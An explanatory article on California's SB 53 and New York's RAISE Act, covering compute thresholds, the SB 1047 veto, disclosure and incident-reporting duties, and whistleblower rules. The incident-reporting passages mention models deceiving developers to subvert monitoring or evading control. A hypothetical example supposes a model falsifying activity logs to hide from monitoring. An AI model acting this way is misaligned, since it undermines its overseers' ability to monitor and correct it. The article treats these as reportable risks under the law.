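# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: state frontier AI safety law without a federal statute

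## Why frontier AI safety law was left to the states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both require the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to a state office. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026, so the binding US rules on frontier AI safety come from state legislatures.

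The federal government first required safety information from frontier developers in October 2023, under a presidential order that the next president revoked in January 2025. While the order was in force, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill than SB 53, and the governor vetoed it. That veto shaped much of what SB 53 includes and leaves out.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

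A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trains at great expense on very large amounts of data, and that many different products can use. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their day. Because a law needs a more precise definition, both statutes count a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) computing operations to train it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold refers to the total number of operations over the whole of training (the "training compute"), not the computer's speed.

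According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for training at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running continuously for a year. Newer chips are faster, though no real training run reaches the rated speed.

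xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above the threshold of 10^26 operations in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If Epoch's estimate is even roughly correct, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is wrong to place the threshold several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. Epoch also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. If that trend holds, a fixed threshold will soon cover many models that are not at the frontier.

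Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as a proxy for what a model can do starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater potential for misuse or accident. The practical case is stronger than this theoretical one. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas results on dangerous-capability tests exist only afterwards and user numbers only after release. A cloud provider can confirm the compute figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

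The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute indicates risk only indirectly, through capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and rejects it as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) added in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers were shifting computing power from training to use, so that models could work through problems at length before answering. A threshold on training compute does not count the compute spent this way.

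Both papers conclude that compute can serve as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but that other criteria should determine what happens next. The two statutes add a second filter by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against relying on company size because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

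### The federal turn of 2025

The 10^26 threshold came from the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies developing models above it to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Biden administration used the same threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025 that placed a number of requirements on models above it (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

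President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated policy and required agencies to find and undo actions taken under the old order that conflicted with that policy. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Framework. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and because Congress had never written the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 into a statute, they ended when the order was revoked.

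Only voluntary commitments remained. The leading developers had promised to test their models and publish safety policies, and most did so to some degree. But Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, found that practice varied between companies and that no law required them to publish such policies. Congress was still deadlocked on comprehensive AI legislation when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. That year, the Senate rejected a proposal to stop the states from regulating AI by 99 votes to 1.

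### State power and preemption

American states can regulate companies without permission from Congress. The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including the police power, a general authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court relied on this power to uphold a state law under which the city of Cambridge fined a man for refusing a smallpox vaccination.

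A state can also use this power to regulate out-of-state companies that sell there. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very tight confinement, and farms in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Supreme Court let the ban stand in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). But states may not use the power to favour their own businesses over those from other states, and courts can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits.

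Preemption is the larger threat to state AI law. Because federal law is supreme, a valid federal law displaces state law that stands in its way, either expressly or by conflict. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws relating to airline prices, routes or services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this prevented state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer-protection law against misleading fare advertisements. Conflict preemption needs no such clause and applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state rule would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued under local law because her car had no airbag. She lost because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

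When Congress regulates something, it also decides whether states may set stricter rules. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so states may require more, and many do. The Federal Meat Inspection Act works as a ceiling. It bars state requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones, and the Supreme Court relied on that bar in 2012 to block California's stricter rules on how slaughterhouses treat pigs that cannot walk. A federal AI law that required less than SB 53 would leave SB 53 in force if Congress made the federal law a floor, but could override SB 53 if Congress made it a ceiling.

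Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, so the two state laws have little federal law to conflict with. A president cannot fill that gap alone, because an executive order overrides state law only if it rests on authority from Congress or the Constitution. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025 to counter state AI laws, works largely through lawsuits and pressure through federal funding.

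### SB 1047 and its veto

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law went well beyond disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harm" that a model caused or materially enabled, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

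Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have examined compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

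The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages. Fines on developers could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million, respectively, for a model at the bottom of the covered range. These fines applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

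Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the controversy to the new liability, to fears that the cluster rules would amount to surveillance of customers, and to the shutdown duty, which worried people who release models for others to download and modify. The final text partly addressed this last concern by requiring developers to shut down only copies under their own control. Critics also called the compute threshold rigid. It was more flexible than they suggested, because a state agency was to update the number of operations every year from 2027, although the agency could not replace compute with another measure.

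Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of where it was used. These objections are in tension, because covering small models would have widened the law while exempting basic functions would have narrowed it.

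The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. The center is an interested party, since its affiliated advocacy group had co-sponsored the bill, and Newsom's veto message mentions neither lobbying nor party pressure. In the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". But he asked for a better empirical basis. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then preparing guidance on national security risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

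### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for a report on workable guardrails. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions on it, and published the final report in June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

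Bommasani and colleagues described a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act early, on thin evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary; if they wait for firm evidence, it may arrive together with the harm. The paper proposed using policy to produce the evidence. Developers know most about their own systems, so the state should require them to publish what they know about safety practices, testing and risk. This means trusting companies that have reasons to present their own products favourably, so the paper argued that outsiders must be able to check the claims. It cited the history of tobacco and oil, where companies held evidence of harm while misleading the public, but said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

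They looked to outside evaluators and employees to do the checking. Evaluators would need legal protection when they probe a company's models, and employees would need protection from retaliation when they report a danger. Several commenters on the draft doubted that outside evaluation was ready for this role, because the field was immature, with no settled standards and poor access to the models.

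The report also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It recommended starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms so that trivial reports would not crowd out serious ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that such a system needs staff to read and investigate reports, and that in medicine compliance has sometimes been low even where reporting is compulsory. They raised a similar problem with thresholds, because an earlier New York law on AI had let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many may have concluded that it did not.

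MultiState found these principles strikingly similar to the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The two overlap on published protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside assessment, but the report did not recommend the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown duty or its liability provisions.

Within weeks of the report, Senator Scott Wiener announced a broader SB 53 in a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He was rebuilding the bill, until then mainly about whistleblowers, around the working group's recommendations. On social media he described the difference from the year before as "No liability." The new bill adopted the recommendations on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It did not require an independent audit, so the state would depend largely on what developers chose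 to write about themselves and on employees willing to contradict them. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

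## California's SB 53: who is covered and what they must do

The California Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7 on 12 September 2025 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The enacted text puts developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10, and the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, starting at section 1107 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A separate part, on a public computing cluster called CalCompute, takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

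SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they handle catastrophic risk, follow it, and send some information confidentially to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The statute sets no limit on how risky a model may be and does not require an official to approve one, so each company decides whether to release its models.

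### Two tiers of developer

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Planned compute counts too, so the law applies from the start of a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data), reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material changes.

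A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. Revenue from any source counts. A carmaker with an AI laboratory could therefore qualify with its first frontier model, even though a start-up with a more capable model and few customers would not.

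Frontier developers below SB 53's revenue line must publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. They do not have to write a framework or publish any assessment of catastrophic risk, the duties that would matter most if their models were dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to the revenue line in a joint letter, quoted at length in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). They repeated the warning in the governor's expert report that small companies can also build dangerous models, but they wrongly implied that SB 53 ignored smaller developers altogether.

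The groups also asked the legislature to clarify that a developer's duties end where an unrelated company substantially modifies its model, but the legislature did not. The definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for the original training run and for a developer's changes to "a preceding foundation model", but does not specify whether that earlier model must be the developer's own. On a literal reading, a company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model might become a frontier developer.

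In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. The true number could be higher, because the count relied on public information about each company's training runs. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic had described itself as one of the developers whose systems the law would govern.

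Only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, including the thresholds in them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

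### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which combines a minimum amount of harm with a list of causes. A risk counts if it is foreseeable and material, and if what the company does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses or damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

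- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer must still count the risk if the only other source is a rival's model. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property loss.

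The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit is not a catastrophic risk under the statute's list of causes, however many people it harms. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate places over several months, each incident might be too small to count.

### Critical safety incidents

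Unlike a catastrophic risk, which might happen, a critical safety incident is an event that has happened and that the developer must report. Section 22757.11 defines four kinds of incident, which differ in the actual harm they require.

| Event involving a frontier model | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or copies out the model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
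| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm of some kind, which can be property damage alone |
| The developer or user loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it injures even one person. A theft that hurts nobody does not qualify on its own, so the developer would not have to report it, even if thieves copied all the weights of the world's most capable model. For a catastrophic risk that materialises, the law does not specify whether the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, or whether a smaller harm from the same danger is enough.

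Deception by a model is the only event on the list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count, so developers can test for it without reporting every positive result. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer's own staff will usually be the first to judge whether it does.

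The whistleblower provisions in the Labor Code use slightly different definitions. They cover all foundation models, not only those above the compute threshold, and they include theft of model weights that leads to property damage or loss, even if no one is injured. An event can therefore count as a critical safety incident under the employee protections even if the company does not have to report it.

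### Frameworks and transparency reports

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them. It must also describe the mitigations the developer applies based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

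The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or its own staff, its response to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out. It must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and when the company will revise the framework. It must also address catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around oversight.

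None of this sets a minimum standard. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside assessors could comply by saying so. The duty to follow the framework is stricter, because it turns a company's published promises into legal obligations. But it also gives companies a reason to promise little, since vague commitments are easier to keep.

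In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as their models became more powerful, whereas a common legal duty would hold them all to the same rules. The law can slow such cuts, but a company can still rewrite its framework without anyone's consent. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

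Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Smaller frontier developers do not have to include anything else, such as information about the model's dangers.

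A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. Companies can include this in a system card or model card, the technical documents many already publish with new models.

The duty to publish a report applies only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore send a model to outside testers, or use it widely among its own staff, without publishing a report. Large developers also have some flexibility over what counts as "substantially modified", because each must explain in its framework how it decides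 whether a model has changed enough to require a new report.

The statute also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The statute exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Its text applies the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk to both tiers of developer, although the Institute for Law & AI describes the ban as applying to large frontier developers.

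### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Transparency reports cover only models that a company releases, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. Large frontier developers must therefore send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform OES in writing. The provision covers "any assessment" a company has done, but does not itself prescribe how often or how thoroughly to assess.

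The trade groups considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might steal them. The statute addresses the concern about theft by requiring OES to protect the reports and limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

Both tiers of developer must report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. The report must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company can file an amended report when it learns more. That option, the short description, and the fact that the period starts only at discovery answer the trade groups' objection that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days.

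When people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt because of an incident, the developer has 24 hours to notify a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this notice goes to those who can respond quickest and is separate from the report to OES, which is still due within 15 days. Some summaries instead describe the 24-hour rule as a faster deadline for reporting to OES. The rule applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which, except in cases of deception, means that some harm has occurred.

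Members of the public can also report incidents. OES must review what developers send and may choose whether to review what the public sends.

### Secrecy and the federal alternative

A developer can redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 has no clause letting the Attorney General request unredacted copies, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

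Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and reports from covered employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. The Attorney General and OES may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

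From 1 January 2027, OES must also send the governor and the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so if few incidents occur in a year, OES may be able to disclose little without identifying the company.

The statute also lets a federal rule substitute for California's incident-reporting requirements. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule need not require reports to California. Once a developer declares to OES that it will follow the designated rule, it satisfies California's incident-reporting section by meeting the federal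 standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53, even if the federal document is only guidance. OES must withdraw the designation if the rule stops meeting the conditions for it.

This alternative applies only to section 22757.13, on incident reporting. A developer would still have to comply with section 22757.12, which requires the framework, the transparency report and the summaries of internal risk, and bans misleading statements. Congress could preempt more of the law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

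### Enforcement

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The trade groups complained of a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", though a less severe violation can draw a smaller penalty.

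The penalty section, 22757.15, covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for those that fail to. Other California laws may apply to either kind of company, because the act leaves existing duties and remedies intact. The statute does not define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a document published a month late counts as one violation or thirty.

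SB 53 gives OES no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a danger involves no breach of the law. The state might therefore learn from an incident report of a serious problem that neither office can order the developer to fix. The state also needs staff to read what it receives, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the work could cost OES a few million dollars a year.

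### Whistleblowers

The state gets most of its information from the developers themselves, but employees can contradict it. The Labor Code gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. No frontier developer, large or small, may punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract or policy to prevent one. A disclosure is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's publication and reporting rules.

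SB 53's whistleblower protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not expressly cover disclosures to the press. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

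Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 preserves, protects every employee who reports a violation of law to the government. It could therefore protect a software engineer with no safety role who reports that a company broke its framework or concealed an incident. The restriction to covered employees matters mainly when someone reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law.

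Critics think the restriction leaves out too many people. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, compared SB 53 with federal laws for the aviation, motor vehicle and railway industries, which protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. The governor's expert report had recommended including contractors. According to the Institute for Law & AI, frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so the law can exclude people hired to find dangers. The institute also considers the term "covered employee" unclear, because a court might read it to include everyone who works on information security or only a small team that deals with catastrophic risks.

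The Labor Code does not support San Francisco Public Press's further claim that employees have no protection until harm has occurred, except where they correctly predict a catastrophe. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, and needs a reasonable belief but does not have to be right. Actual harm is part of most of the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition is used to determine which employees are covered. The critics do have a point that the size of a danger can be hard to judge. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, compared the requirement to needing "a crystal ball", and the Institute for Law & AI fears that employees will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new kind of risk threatens more than 50 people.

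Commentators agree less about what an employee can win in court. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects more litigation over what relief is available. The Institute for Law & AI believes an employee who sues over retaliation could obtain damages. The new section mentions only injunctions and legal fees, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so the Institute's reading is plausible. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which alone would do little to deter retaliation.

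Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, defended the narrower definition to San Francisco Public Press as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. He argued that if too many people had these rights, more would use them unfairly against their employers, and that companies did not want whistleblowers to drag them through disputes "in public or in private". The concern about publicity is weak, because SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosures and keeps employees' reports to the state out of public records. The concern about the number of complaints is more relevant, but it would also justify restricting whistleblowers in any other industry.

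Wiener defended the law by saying that it protects people who report dangerous practices even if those practices are legal. This goes further than section 1102.5, which covers only violations of law, although the transport laws and California's rules for health care workers already protected such reports. The trade groups opposed the addition, arguing that one industry did not need its own whistleblower law and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for companies to apply.

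### Four invented developers

The following companies are invented. Each figure for compute is for the company's largest model, and each figure for revenue includes affiliates.

| Developer | Compute (operations) | Revenue last year | Status | What it owes under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | Large frontier developer | Framework, full transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, incident reports, accurate statements about risk and about its framework, all the whistleblower duties |
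| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $90 million | Frontier developer | Short transparency reports, incident reports, accurate statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection without the anonymous channel |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 | $30 billion | Not covered | Nothing |
| Dogwood | 10^24 | $5 million | Not covered | Nothing |

Cedar is far richer than Alder, but the law does not cover it because its model is below the compute threshold. If Cedar improved the model with another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and Cedar would become a large frontier developer with every duty on the list. If Cedar then bought Birch, Cedar's revenue would count toward Birch's because the two would be affiliates, and Birch would move up to the higher tier too.

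Suppose Alder and Birch each discover that a frontier model has been falsifying its activity logs during ordinary work to hide from monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Each must report to OES within 15 days, even though nobody has been hurt. If neither reports, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from Alder, but SB 53 provides no civil penalty against Birch. If intruders had instead copied both companies' weights without injuring anyone, SB 53 would not have required either company to report the theft.

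### What the late amendments removed

Several of these gaps date from the last weeks before the vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how the bill had narrowed since the committee first approved it, and attributed the changes to "opposition concerns". The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Some kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they involved actual harm, and the ban on misleading statements gained its good-faith exception. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and would instead give the state confidential summaries.

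Before the amendments of 5 September, the bill would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The Attorney General could also have changed by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the enacted law, developers report incidents to OES, and the Department of Technology makes recommendations about coverage.

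The legislature also dropped the independent audit requirement. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing. The audit would not have tested whether the protocol was adequate. Under the enacted law, the state relies on the company's own account of whether it followed its protocol, unless an employee speaks up or the Attorney General investigates.

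The trade groups welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill unless the legislature changed it further. Among other changes, they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which the enacted law does not provide. The sponsors had promoted the bill as modest. A letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies, quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, called its requirements minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

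No public record shows who asked for which change. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name those involved. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Newsom signed the narrower bill and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

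## New York's RAISE Act: what was cut and what was added

New York's law now closely resembles SB 53, but it began as a much stricter bill. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Like SB 1047, the bill they passed prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It combines SB 53's disclosure duties with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a state office that can write rules.

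### A signature in exchange for amendments

New York's legislature usually does not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, and she can wait until the end of the year to request a controversial one. MultiState cites a ban on non-compete agreements, which lawmakers passed in June 2023 and Hochul requested, then vetoed, that December. The delay leaves months for bargaining. The governor cannot edit a bill herself, but she can offer to sign it if the legislature promises a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the new law. The name comes from New York's numbering of each year's new laws as chapters.

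According to New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024), the governor, legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors negotiate chapter amendments in private. The governor then signs the original bill and issues a memo outlining the agreed changes, and the sponsors commit to a vote on them in the next session. John Kaehny, who runs the government reform group Reinvent Albany, told New York Focus that the practice makes the state government less accountable and that some of Hochul's amendments had undermined the basic intent of bills. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) acknowledges that experts also use the process to fix technical problems.

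Hochul therefore signed the same text in December that the legislature had passed in June. Some summaries from that winter describe the promised changes as though they were already law. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* distinguished the signed text from the promised changes, but wrongly predicted that some rules would survive the amendment.

Because of the delay, New York's ban on unsafe releases applied, on paper, for eight days in March 2026. The original RAISE Act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and an original law stays in force until its amendment is enacted, as the New York lawyer Hani Sarji explains. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists the original act as in force from 19 March. The amendment, S 8828, passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March.

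### What the amendment removed

Section 1421 of the original act, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. Using a model in-house counted as deployment unless the purpose was to train, develop or evaluate models.

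Neither duty appears in S 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. The amendment repealed and replaced the entire original article. Its opening findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but no section requires them to do so. Under the amended act, a developer can release a model it considers dangerous if it publishes an accurate report and its framework does not commit it to withholding the model.

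The amendment also changed who must comply. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A model counted as frontier if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model's computing cost more than $5 million.

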